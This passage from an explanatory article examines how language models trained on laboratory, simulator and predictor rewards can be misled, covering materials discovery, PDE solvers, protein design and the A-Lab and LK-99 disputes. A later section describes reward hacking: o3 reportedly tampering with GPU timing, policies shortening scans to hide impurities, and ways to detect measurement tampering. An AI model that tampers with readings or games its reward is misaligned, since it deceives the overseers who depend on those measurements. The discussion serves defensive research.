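All the models used Periodic's own software tools, so Neon's lead over its rivals can't come from having better tools, although it may have had more practice with them. At a similar cost per problem, these tools gave 3.8 times the success rate of a system based on Claude Code with standard diffraction software. A heading in 网易's article gives 2.7 per cent as the starting point for the rise to 55.3 per cent, but doesn't identify the model or tools behind that figure, so the rise doesn't measure what reinforcement learning achieved.

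Before reinforcement learning, Periodic continued the model's ordinary text training on a mixture of scientific papers, code and experimental data, a stage known as mid-training. The company found that reinforcement learning worked better after this stage. To separate the effect of the rewards from that of mid-training, it would have to compare Neon with a copy that had only the mid-training, using the same tools and problems.

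To check for memorised answers, Periodic prepared another 198 problems from chemical systems that it had removed from the training data. Neon again beat the other leading models, although the company acknowledges that these problems are easier than FrontierXRD. This result is the best sign that the training taught a skill that carries over to unfamiliar compounds, but it doesn't show that the skill extends beyond reading diffraction patterns. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the founders consider it an open question how well a model trained on superconductors would do with magnets, let alone with a distant field such as fluid mechanics.

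Fedus's favourite precedent for learning from stored measurements is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which was trained on decades of laboratory-determined structures. AlphaFold learned to reproduce known answers, so its success is evidence that measurements are useful as training data, but not that they are useful as rewards. Materials science has no comparable collection. Fedus says that a twenty-year-old simulation result is nearly useless if nobody knows what it was meant to test or whether the outcome was good. His company therefore records the hypothesis, procedure and result of each experiment. It tried having scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, which they disliked, and now uses voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

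It is harder to reward a model for what happens when a laboratory follows its recipe. Contrary Research describes a complete loop in which Periodic measures each new material and uses the result to update the model. But Agarwal said in April that Periodic's models were mostly learning to analyse data. The next step, he said, was to train them to propose better experiments, with rewards from fast learned models and simulations as well as from the laboratory. In the October podcast, Fedus said that testing the system's hypotheses in the laboratory was non-negotiable. His statement commits the company to running experiments, but it doesn't show what happened when models were trained on the results.

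### Laboratory loops that leave the model unchanged

A laboratory can also improve a process without training the model that directs it, and GPT-5's work at Ginkgo is the clearest example. But it is unclear how much of the 40 per cent saving there came from GPT-5's choices and how much came from testing 36,000 mixtures. Separating the two would require comparing GPT-5 with another method of choosing the same number of mixtures.

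An unchanged model can use a result as soon as the data arrive, without waiting for enough rollouts to make an update worthwhile, and a misleading batch doesn't affect its weights. But training could turn the lessons of one project into a better starting point for the next, which is what Periodic hopes to achieve.

Radical AI's approach lies between the two because it feeds measurements back into the predictor. Its system also searches publications for ideas, and Rock-Torcivia reports that it may plan the next experiment while instruments examine the last product. Better predictions can lead to better proposals, but Rock-Torcivia does not describe the laboratory rewarding a language model for a proposal that worked.

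Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* asks existing models, with no further training, to find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers need for stacking memory and processors. It uses quantum-mechanical calculations rather than laboratory measurements to judge the candidates. All seven models found new materials by this standard, led by GPT-5.6 Sol with an average of 4.0 per run and Claude Opus 5 with 3.4.

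Discovered Materials also lists how many of the materials have a plausible synthesis route. GPT-5.6 Sol has one such material, and the other six models have none. The company is trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory, but its leaderboard scores come from calculations. If a developer used those scores as a reward, training would favour materials that perform well in calculations, including many that nobody yet knows how to make.

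## Do simulators and learned predictors work as well as measurements?

Most rewards that researchers call physical come from a simulator or a learned predictor instead of a measurement, so the policy is rewarded without anyone making the design it proposes.

The main reason is that reinforcement learning needs so many scores. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI research, where each experiment trains a small language model and measures how well it predicts text. A run with 100 updates, 32 problems per update and 8 attempts per problem needs 25,600 scores, which would cost more than $16 million if each experiment took 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 processor. A laboratory that tests 25 alloys a day, about as many as Radical AI does, would need almost three years to produce that many scores.

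Simulators and learned predictors also return scores quickly, so the policy hardly changes before a rollout's score arrives, and their scores are usually repeatable. A simulator normally gives the same output for the same input, so random noise doesn't create false differences between equally good rollouts. But its errors repeat too, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

### Rewards from equations

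In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature or water height changes across space and time. Engineers usually solve these equations approximately, by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps. Checking that a program runs isn't enough, because it can run without an error message and still give a badly wrong answer.

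The verifier runs each program on hidden problems and compares the output with a reference solution from another numerical solver. The reward is

R = V × exp(−E/T₁) × exp(−D/T₂)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the size of the program's error relative to the reference solution, D measures how consistent the output is with the equation, and T₁ and T₂ are tolerances that set how fast the reward falls. With a tolerance of 0.1, an error of 1 per cent multiplies the reward by 0.90, an error of 10 per cent by 0.37, and an error of 50 per cent by 0.007. Cai and colleagues derive this curve from a pass/fail test with an uncertain threshold. If the acceptable error follows an exponential distribution with mean T₁, exp(−E/T₁) is the probability that the program passes.

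The consistency term uses the residual, which is what remains after substituting a solution into the equation. An exact solution has a residual of zero, but a solution on a grid almost always has a nonzero residual, and so does the reference. D is therefore the difference between the program's residual and the reference's, divided by the reference's. If the reward favored the smallest residual instead, a program could get full marks for consistency by returning the same temperature everywhere and at all times, which satisfies the heat equation exactly whatever the starting conditions. Under the rule that Cai and colleagues use, a residual of zero gives D = 1, the same as a residual twice the reference's.

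The models first learned from examples covering 71 standard numerical methods. Cai and colleagues tested what the accuracy term adds by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it, leaving out the consistency term both times.

| Programs that passed | Reward for validity only | Reward for validity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equations used in training, one attempt | 58% | 71% |
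| Equations used in training, at least one of eight attempts | 76% | 84% |
| New equations, one attempt | 3% | 10% |
| New equations, at least one of eight attempts | 21% | 33% |

On the equations used in training, the accuracy term added 8 to 13 percentage points. The benefit of the consistency term is less clear. With all three terms, a model of the same size passed in one attempt 68 per cent of the time on the training equations, slightly less than without the consistency term. On new equations it passed within eight attempts 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent in the table. These figures come from separate comparisons, so they are only weak evidence that the consistency term helps with new equations.

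A simulator works well here because the task is to solve a stated equation, and an accurate numerical solution is almost exactly what people want. The reward can't push accuracy beyond that of the reference solution, because a more accurate program would lose reward for disagreeing with it. The reward also doesn't test whether the equation describes a real fluid correctly.

*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* tests whether training on simulated answers helps models solve problems from outside the simulator. Its software assembles random scenes from blocks, springs and pulleys, simulates them, and generates questions such as how fast a block is moving after five seconds. Training on about 6,400 of these questions raised scores on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad by 5 to 10 percentage points, or roughly four to eight problems.

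The software cuts off a simulated recording when an object's acceleration jumps abruptly, because the object may have hit a pulley or fallen off a slope in a way the question doesn't describe. It also repeats each simulation with one object removed or a joint locked, and discards the question if the answer stays the same, because the policy could otherwise earn reward while ignoring part of the scene. Olympiad problems are idealised, like the simulations, so the result doesn't show that the policy would predict the motion of real blocks any better.

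### Rewards from calculated energies

For new materials, calculated energy is the usual substitute for a measurement. A crystal is unlikely to break down into other compounds of the same elements if its energy is lower than theirs, and quantum-mechanical calculations can estimate these energies before anyone makes the crystal. *Generating Stable Materials with Large Language Model Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes a language model that proposes crystal structures and is trained with a reward based on their energy. The trained model's crystals had higher predicted stability than those from the original model or from one that had only learned from examples, and more of them were previously unreported. Neither result shows that a lab could make the crystals.

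*MAT-PREF* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) uses calculated values as the answer key for a benchmark of 10,837 multiple-choice questions about replacing one element in a known crystal with another. One question asks which element should replace strontium in strontium titanate to give the most negative formation energy, a measure of stability. The Materials Project, a public database, lists −3.510 electronvolts per atom for calcium, −3.470 for barium, −3.120 for lead and −2.450 for cadmium, so the answer calcium scores 1 and the others score 0. Leung and colleagues call such values "a form of world feedback", but they all come from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical approximation, rather than from laboratory measurements.

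The training worked well by the benchmark's own standard and cost less than $50. After learning from written examples, an eight-billion-parameter model correctly answered 47.9 per cent of questions on three families of crystal it had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 71.6 per cent. A model about 30 times larger, without special training, scored 45.4 per cent.

Leung and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model usually give answers it could already reach. They note that before this training, at least one of eight attempts was right about 90 per cent of the time. But eight random guesses among four options would include the right one about as often, so that figure is weak evidence of what the model could do.

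The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and ignore how to make the compound. Leung and colleagues kept an energy question if the best option led by at least 0.02 electronvolts per atom. They acknowledge that some margins are smaller than the method's typical uncertainty. An error that shifts every option equally doesn't change the reward, which depends only on the options' order. If an error changes the order, the policy earns reward for reproducing the mistake, and an answer based on a correct measurement scores zero. This risk is greater for questions about the band gap, which affects how well a material conducts electricity, because the calculations have larger systematic errors there.

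### Rewards from learned predictors

Reinforcement learning from experimental feedback (RLXF) fits a predictor to assay data, then rewards new sequences with the predictor's score instead of measuring each one. *Functional Alignment of Protein Language Models via Reinforcement Learning with Experimental Feedback* (Blalock, Seshadri and Romero) applies it to CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein that glows without needing oxygen. The reward is useful because a protein language model learns from the amino-acid sequences of natural proteins, and its training doesn't particularly favor proteins brighter than natural ones.

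The researchers then had living cells make some of the designs, each with five mutations, and measured their fluorescence. More of the designs from the trained models worked and were brighter than CreiLOV, with the brightest about 16 times as bright as CreiLOV. A later account, *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* (2025), extends the method to five protein families and reports the most fluorescent CreiLOV variants so far.

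Unlike with the crystals, laboratory measurements here confirmed that training on a stand-in had improved the real property. The designs also stayed fairly close to the predictor's training data, differing from CreiLOV in only five places. *Steering generative models for protein design* (2026) notes that the training limits how far the model drifts from its original state.

Reinforcement learning may not be the best use of the measurements, even though RLXF succeeded with it. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* compares several methods when only a few hundred measurements are available, and finds advantages in using a predictor to guide a generator as it produces each sequence, without retraining the generator.

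A reward can also reflect the predictor's confidence. Leung and colleagues cite rbio1, a 2025 project in which Istrate and colleagues trained a language model with "biological world models as soft verifiers". A soft verifier returns a degree of confidence instead of a pass or fail. If a biological model gives a 70 per cent chance that switching off one gene changes another's activity, the answer "yes" could earn 0.7 and "no" 0.3. Doubtful predictions should therefore influence training less than confident ones.

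Group-relative advantages can cancel that benefit. Suppose two of four rollouts answer "yes" and two answer "no". The advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3 or 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Lin and colleagues' own system subtracts the mean without that division, which keeps the doubtful prediction's influence small.

### How optimisation finds blind spots

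*In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) describes a failure in drug design with docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. A policy can raise the docking score by attaching long, flexible chains of carbon atoms, because the chains touch the protein in more places. But they also make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross cell membranes.

Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for such failures without a laboratory. They split molecules with known activity against a protein into two halves and fitted three predictors, two on the first half, differing only in random seed, and one on the second. Software then designed molecules to maximise the score from one of the first two predictors. If the designs were really active, the other predictors should have rated them highly too. The score being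 optimised rose, but the other two lagged behind and sometimes fell.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and found a simpler explanation. The predictors already disagreed about ordinary molecules that none of them had seen. For EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs block, the first predictor gave its top-scoring ordinary molecules 0.5 to 0.6, while the predictor fitted to the other half of the data gave the same molecules less than 0.2. The datasets held only 667 to 842 molecules each, with as few as 40 active. When Langevin and colleagues built tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start, the failure did not appear. They don't rule out that optimisation exploits predictors, and they note that the designed molecules tend to be unstable or impossible to make.

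Under either explanation, a predictor overestimates the designs it scores highest, as the value-plus-error model implies, but the remedies differ. More and better data could fix predictors that disagree about ordinary molecules. If the policy is proposing molecules unlike any in the data, a developer has to keep it closer to the molecules in the data or measure some of the new ones.

*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to restrict optimization against learned predictors. The team designed EGFR drugs using three predictors, for activity against the protein, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. Without the restriction, all the predicted properties improved, but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs and differed greatly from the predictors' training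 data.

Their remedy gives a molecule zero reward unless it is similar enough to at least one molecule in each predictor's training data. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and they searched for the thresholds that best balanced reliability and predicted quality, arriving at 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for crossing membranes. The resulting molecules shared a characteristic substructure with known EGFR drugs and included an approved drug. This is encouraging, but the rule achieves reliability by ruling out the most novel designs, including any that would have worked.

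*Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between ranking finished designs with a predictor and training on its scores. The predictor's errors can spoil a ranking, but in training the policy also learns to produce more of the molecules that cause those errors.

### Measure, refit and move slowly

A developer can let the policy explore further by measuring its highest-scoring designs and updating the predictor with the results. Lin and colleagues tested this with a policy that proposes changes to how small language models are built and trained. GPT-6 Sol acts as a "research world model", using the results of 100 real experiments to predict how much each new proposal would improve on a reference recipe. These experiments run on computers, but each real result is expensive, as in laboratory work.

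If a predictor has access to old results, the policy can exploit it by repeating a proposal that has already succeeded. The predictor may correctly predict another success, but the repeat would teach the researchers nothing new. Lin and colleagues therefore rank a repeat below every valid proposal in its group. If the valid proposals score −0.5, 0.2 and 1.1, the repeat scores −0.5 minus a fixed margin. They also give valid proposals a bonus for using an idea uncommon in the group, and cap predicted gains so that a few extreme predictions don't dominate an update.

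After training steps 16, 40 and 64, Lin and colleagues ran the current policy's highest-rated proposals as real experiments and gave GPT-6 Sol the results. Over 96 steps, the rewards for nearly 25,000 proposals were based on 200 real experiments, including the original 100. To examine the predictor more closely, they extended training to 128 steps with a fourth round of experiments, and compared this run with one in which GPT-6 Sol saw only the original 100 results.

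| Check against real experiments | Original results only | With new results added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between predicted and real advantages (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | Fell from 0.69 at step 16 to −0.42 at step 128 | Stayed between 0.50 and 0.71 |
| Pairs of proposals ranked correctly | Fell from 72% to 37% | Stayed between 61% and 69% |
| Gap between predicted and real reward | About 2.0 at step 96 | 0.85 at step 96, then 0.17 at step 128 |

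By the end, the predictor without new results was less accurate than a coin toss, so its rewards were pushing the policy in the wrong direction. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to how one family of models was trained would earn a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, but the actual reward was −1.46. In the run without new results, the policy used this change in 30 per cent of its proposals for that family at first and 79 per cent by step 64. In the other run, the first round of experiments exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8 per cent.

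The choice of which proposals to test also mattered. The policy's proposals improved standard language models that it had not trained on by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The average improvement fell to 14.8 when the 100 extra experiments were a random set fixed before training, and to 10.8 when they were a random selection of the current policy's proposals. Lin and colleagues think that random selection misses the overrated ideas that training is about to reinforce. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals averaged only 6.5, so the policy became better at proposing experiments than the model that judged it.

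Testing only the designs that the predictor scores highest corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because the policy stops producing designs that the predictor underrates. A developer who wants to find those designs also has to measure some proposals with middling scores or uncertain predictions.

The policy must also not change too much between rounds. A developer can make fewer updates before the next measurements, penalise drift from the starting model, or set a boundary like the one Yoshizawa and colleagues use. A drift penalty can fail when a predictor occasionally makes enormous errors, so capping the reward as well is sensible.

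Protein researchers already use similar loops. *Functional protein design and enhancement with ontology reinforcement iteration*, by He, Qin and colleagues, describes a cycle in which a model generates proteins, a laboratory measures them, and the results update the model. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* trains a protein model without a predictor, using pairs of sequences ranked by measured performance, though its tests used existing measurements. A materials laboratory that handles 25 samples a day would need four days to run the 100 extra experiments that Lin and colleagues ran by step 96.

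### When a stand-in is good enough

A simulator or learned predictor is good enough for training if it usually ranks the current policy's rollouts in the right order. Its scores don't have to be exact, because overestimating every rollout by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. The predictor with new results ranked only 61 to 69 per cent of pairs correctly, but the policy still improved, because errors that don't favour one type of proposal tend to cancel out over thousands of rollouts.

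High accuracy on old data is weak evidence that a predictor will keep working, since GPT-6 Sol ranked 72 per cent of pairs correctly at step 16 and then failed without new results. The developer should measure new pairs from the current policy. With 100 independent pairs, the accuracy estimate has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a predictor that is right 69 per cent of the time from random guessing. If accuracy has dropped since the last round, the developer should stop training and refit the predictor.

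Refitting a simulator or predictor can't add an outcome that it leaves out. More accurate energies would improve predictions of stability, but they wouldn't show whether a recipe makes the compound. To predict that, the model needs data from syntheses, and even then it may rely on a shortcut, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it favoured the hotter of two Altrove recipes. A policy trained on those judgements would probably keep raising the temperature, even after its products began to melt or evaporate. The predicted purity might keep rising too, with the error unnoticed until someone tested the recipes in a furnace.

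## How can a physical measurement mislead the training?

A recipe tested in a real furnace can still get the wrong reward. The analysis software may misread the measurement, the laboratory may have measured a property that doesn't represent the one it wants, or something in the apparatus may have raised the score. The best-documented cases mostly come from work that didn't involve training a language model, but they matter here because training on those scores would have reinforced whatever produced them.

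### New compounds that were probably old ones

In November 2023, a *Nature* paper by the team behind the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that the automated laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The targets were crystals predicted by calculations to be stable and missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard collection of known structures. Software chose the recipes, robots made and scanned the powders, and other software analyzed the diffraction patterns.

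In the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues describe how an algorithm trained partly on calculated structures first identified the phases in each diffraction pattern. Calculated crystals are on average 4.3 per cent too large in volume, enough to move a peak near 30 degrees by about 0.4 degrees. The team therefore trained neural networks to correct the sizes, which cut the average error to 1.8 per cent.

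A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, then did the refinement. At each step it compared the measured pattern with the calculated one and chose which quantity to adjust, such as the size of the crystal's repeating block or the amount of each phase. It earned reward for lowering R_wp, the usual measure of misfit, and lost reward for crashing the refinement software or taking many steps without improvement. The team trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two known powders, where it recovered the right proportions. But it had no way to replace a wrong phase with the right one, so it could only find the best fit for the list of phases it received.

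The laboratory stopped once the refinement estimated that the target made up more than 50 per cent of the product. For one calcium iron phosphate, the powders in the first four recipes melted into glass at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they formed two other phosphates that had little tendency to react further. A different combination of starting powders formed a more reactive intermediate, and at 1,000 °C it gave a product that was 75 per cent target, so the search ended. The planning software also recorded which pairs of powders had reacted and used these records to rule out later recipes. A misread pattern could therefore have affected more than one experiment.

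Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the A-Lab paper's analysis online soon after publication. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Palgrave co-wrote, then examined every product. The A-Lab paper had listed 36 full successes, two of which needed human help, and seven partial successes with less than 50 per cent of the target. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 full successes.

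| Problem | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure in the fit is not the structure that the database predicted | 8 |
| The predicted crystal is an ordered version of a known disordered one, and nothing shows that the order is there | 24 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

The most common problem is misidentifying how the atoms are arranged. For the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄, the database predicts a crystal in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions in a regular order. Chemists have long known of a related, disordered crystal in which the two metals share the same positions at random and in any proportion. The ordered crystal would produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, which the A-Lab's pattern doesn't have.

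The size of the repeating block also suggests that the A-Lab made the disordered material. The block's edge is 4.214 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) long in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's structure file it is 4.203, which is 26 per cent of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value. A random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium should be 25 per cent of the way. The A-Lab had made a material with the right overall composition, but almost certainly not the predicted crystal.

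X-ray diffraction sometimes can't distinguish an ordered compound from its disordered version. One target was an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony, and chemists had described the disordered version in the 1980s. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the two versions have nearly identical patterns. Measuring which elements are present wouldn't help either, because both versions contain the same ones. Leeman and colleagues prefer the known, disordered compound because it explains the pattern without assuming anything new.

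They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their own fits are limited because they had to trace the data from published plots, and they do not call these fits definitive. But many of their objections are based on peaks that are plainly missing or unexplained, and the tracing is unlikely to have caused those problems.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team later corrected the paper. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the count is now 36 successes out of 57. According to the correction, "new" meant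 new to the team's prediction platform, and partly disordered versions of a target counted as successes.

The corrected count of 36 and the critics' count of zero can largely describe the same powders, because the two groups count different things. Whoever designs a training reward has to decide in advance what counts. If disordered versions count, the policy gains nothing by finding a slower cooling schedule that would let the atoms become ordered. If only ordered crystals are meant to count, software that can't distinguish them from disordered versions will still reward both.

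Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds themselves by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. For each product, they fitted both ordered and disordered models and looked for peaks that only the ordered crystal would produce. Three compounds were new and had a predicted ordered structure. Counting known compounds and related disordered ones would have raised the total to 16.

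Novelty was also harder to check than it looked. In a later, more thorough search, the team found that other chemists had already reported three of the 34 products. One of them was in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". If a developer added a novelty bonus to the reward based on that label, the policy would receive it for a known compound.

The A-Lab has since given software a larger role in interpreting results. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes an AI agent there that interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments, but people still have to verify its findings.

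### A real drop in resistance with the wrong cause

The A-Lab's critics disputed what its X-ray diffraction patterns meant. With LK-99, the instruments recorded a real change in the property people were watching, but that change did not establish that the material was a superconductor.

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields. In 2023, Lee and colleagues claimed that LK-99, a lead phosphate in which copper replaces some of the lead, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Part of their evidence was a sharp drop in resistance as the material cooled.

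Samples of LK-99 often contain copper sulphide, an impurity left by the recipe. Copper sulphide changes its crystal structure a little above 100 °C. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) reports that the resistivity drops by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 during this change. The experiments in *First order transition in Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu₂S* (2023) reproduced the drop in a mixture of LK-99 and copper sulphide, but the resistance never reached zero.

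That makes copper sulphide a possible cause, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from LK-99. In *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), researchers followed the published recipe and saw the same electrical and magnetic anomalies, then measured each material without the other. The pure LK-99 was a strong insulator, with a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, and had none of the anomalies. The pure copper sulphide had a sudden jump in its electrical behaviour and magnetic transitions between about 375 and 400 kelvin (102 to 127 °C).

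A second type of measurement would have exposed the mistake only if it tested for something specific to superconductors, since a magnetic change in that range would have seemed to support the claim. *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) describes tests of resistance, magnetisation and how far a magnetic field penetrates the sample. The tests found no superconductivity, even though the samples also contained copper sulphide.

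Suppose a developer had rewarded recipes with one point for each tenfold drop in resistance. A sample in which an impurity, copper sulphide, carried most of the current might have earned three or four points, while clean LK-99 would have earned none. Although every reading would have been accurate, the policy would have learned to make more copper sulphide.

Requiring zero resistance would remove that incentive, but it would make the reward pass/fail, and recipes might never pass. It is more practical to keep a graded reward and examine the highest-scoring recipes before training continues. If the drop in resistance vanishes once the laboratory removes an impurity, the developer should withdraw the reward for that drop.

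### Scores that came from the apparatus

The circuit described earlier, which picked up radio signals from nearby computers, came from a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. The reading was accurate, and the researchers did want an oscillation. The mistake was to assume that any oscillation would start inside the circuit. Testing the circuit in another room, or with the computers switched off, would have revealed the problem. A materials laboratory makes similar assumptions. For example, a recipe might work only because the powder picks up aluminium from an alumina crucible. The purity figure would then be correct, but the recipe would fail in a crucible made of something else.

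A policy that also controls the instrument can raise its score more directly. If it sets the scan length, for example, it could learn to choose short scans, in which a weak impurity's peaks disappear into the noise and the refinement leaves the impurity out. This raises the measured purity without improving the samples. Each choice would look reasonable, since short scans also save time.

Program run time is an easier physical measurement to take, and METR has already caught o3 tampering with it. The risk is greatest for programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). An ordinary processor sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result, so a fair timer has to wait until the GPU finishes. If a submitted program disables that wait, or moves the work to a queue that the timer doesn't track, the timer stops too early.

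The effect on training can be severe. Suppose a policy writes four programs, and the reward for each is its speed-up over a standard program that takes 5 milliseconds.

| Program | Recorded time | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 5.0 ms | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| Small real improvement | 4.8 ms | 1.04 | −0.58 |
| Larger real improvement | 4.6 ms | 1.09 | −0.58 |
| Timer stopped early | 0.02 ms | 250 | +1.73 |

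The false result gets the highest reward and also obscures the differences between the programs with genuine results, so that an 8 per cent improvement gets almost exactly the same penalty as no improvement.

To fix this, developers can make the timer wait for all the GPU's queues and run it in a separate process that the submitted program can't alter. After the clock stops, they can check the output on fresh inputs to catch programs that save time by returning an old answer. They can also reject times that are physically impossible. If a calculation must read 4 gigabytes and the GPU can read at most 2,000 gigabytes a second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds, so a recorded time of 0.02 milliseconds must be wrong. Capping the rewarded speed-up limits the damage from any remaining tricks.

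The hacker-fixer loop that made KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, harder to game would be expensive to run in a laboratory, because each attempted hack would require a real experiment with equipment such as a furnace or diffractometer.

### Detecting tampered measurements

AI safety researchers call it measurement tampering when an AI system makes the readings indicate an outcome that didn't happen. Moya and colleagues' proof about verifier errors implies that a developer who sees only the readings can't detect perfect tampering.

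Extra measurements help reveal tampering as long as the policy doesn't control all of them. For a battery ceramic, the laboratory could measure purity by diffraction, then density and conductivity on separate instruments. If the policy has interfered with the diffraction scan alone, the product may seem pure but conduct badly. That mismatch is a reason to inspect the sample, though it doesn't prove tampering, because pure powders can also make poor conductors.

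If the model being trained can influence every instrument, all the readings may falsely indicate success. A detector of false successes then needs other evidence, such as the commands sent to the equipment, camera images, or the model's internal activity while it planned the run. Developers can train the detector on runs whose true outcome they know. Runs in which the model had no access to the instruments provide real successes, and staff can stage false ones by swapping samples or editing a log.

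The detector may learn an accidental difference between the two sets. If all the staged cases came from one furnace, it might learn to recognise that furnace. High accuracy on staged tampering is also only indirect evidence of how well the detector catches methods no one thought to stage. The developer can find out more by remeasuring samples from some of the runs the detector cleared, using equipment the model can't reach.

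People should use the detector's alarms to choose which runs to inspect, but the alarms should not affect the reward, for the same reason that METR advises against relying on penalties for detected cheating in code.

### Which defence would have caught which failure?

No single defence would have caught all four of the main cases.

| Defence | A-Lab's disordered compounds | LK-99's impurity | The circuit that worked as a radio | A program that stops the timer early |
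|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis code the policy can't change | No | No | No | Yes, if the timer is protected too |
| A second technique | Only if it can detect the order of the atoms | Yes, if it identifies the impurity or tests for field expulsion | No, because another meter would show the same oscillation | Yes, with a separate clock |
| Blinded controls | Yes, with a known disordered compound | Yes, with pure copper sulphide | Unlikely | No, because the fault is in the submitted program |
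| Independent repetition | Not if the same software reads the pattern | No, because other laboratories saw the same drop | Yes, away from the computers | Yes, on a machine with its own timer |

Protecting the analysis code is the easiest of these. The protection should also cover the raw data, the sample labels and settings such as scan length. Developers may still find a bug in the code halfway through training. If they have kept the raw patterns, they can reanalyse the old samples and compare all the rewards on the same basis.

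A second technique is most useful when it measures something the first one can't. While trying to make a calcium chromium phosphate, Szymanski and colleagues suspected that one of the ingredients was evaporating. Diffraction identified the crystals that remained but couldn't measure what had left the crucible. Elemental analysis found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom, down from 0.66 in the starting mixture, which showed that much of the phosphorus had been lost. A reward based on diffraction alone would have penalised the recipe without showing the cause. But Leeman and colleagues warn that elemental analysis usually averages over a large part of the sample, so a mixture of unwanted compounds can have the right average composition.

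Blinded controls test whether the analysis finds the target only because the target was expected. Leeman and colleagues criticise the practice of looking only for evidence of a new material without trying to explain the pattern with known ones. Staff could label a known lookalike as the target and put it in the queue. If the analysis reports 80 per cent target, the developer knows not to trust the other rewards for that compound. A lookalike checks identity, whereas the calibration standards described earlier mainly check amounts. The controls should not be identifiable to the policy or to the people who approve the fits.

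Repeating an experiment independently can show whether its result depends on one set of equipment. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes how GPT-5.4 proposed a way to improve a reaction used in drug research. An automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists then repeated some of the reactions by hand on a larger scale. The yield was higher for 11 of the 14 pairs of ingredients and more than doubled for eight, so the improvement did not come only from the robots or the tiny volumes they handled.

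Developers also can't tell from a low reward alone which part of the process failed. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, point out that a badly executed experiment and a badly chosen one both lower the same reward. They distinguish the conditions the system ordered, the conditions that occurred and what the instruments observed. If a recipe called for 900 °C and the furnace reached only 850 °C, a developer with a record of both temperatures would know not to blame the recipe.

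These checks take longer than the original measurement, and by the time one fails, training may have used the false reward many times. Correcting the log won't remove the false reward's effect on the weights. The developer should save regular copies of the policy, along with a list of the rollouts used in each update. When a reward turns out to be wrong, training can restart with the corrected score from the last copy saved before that reward was used.

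## Can laboratories supply enough measurements, and accurate enough ones?

A laboratory can supply enough measurements to train a model on a narrow task, but far fewer than reinforcement learning for language models normally uses. Accuracy is a smaller obstacle if the errors are random, although training needs more measurements as errors increase.

### How many results a laboratory can produce

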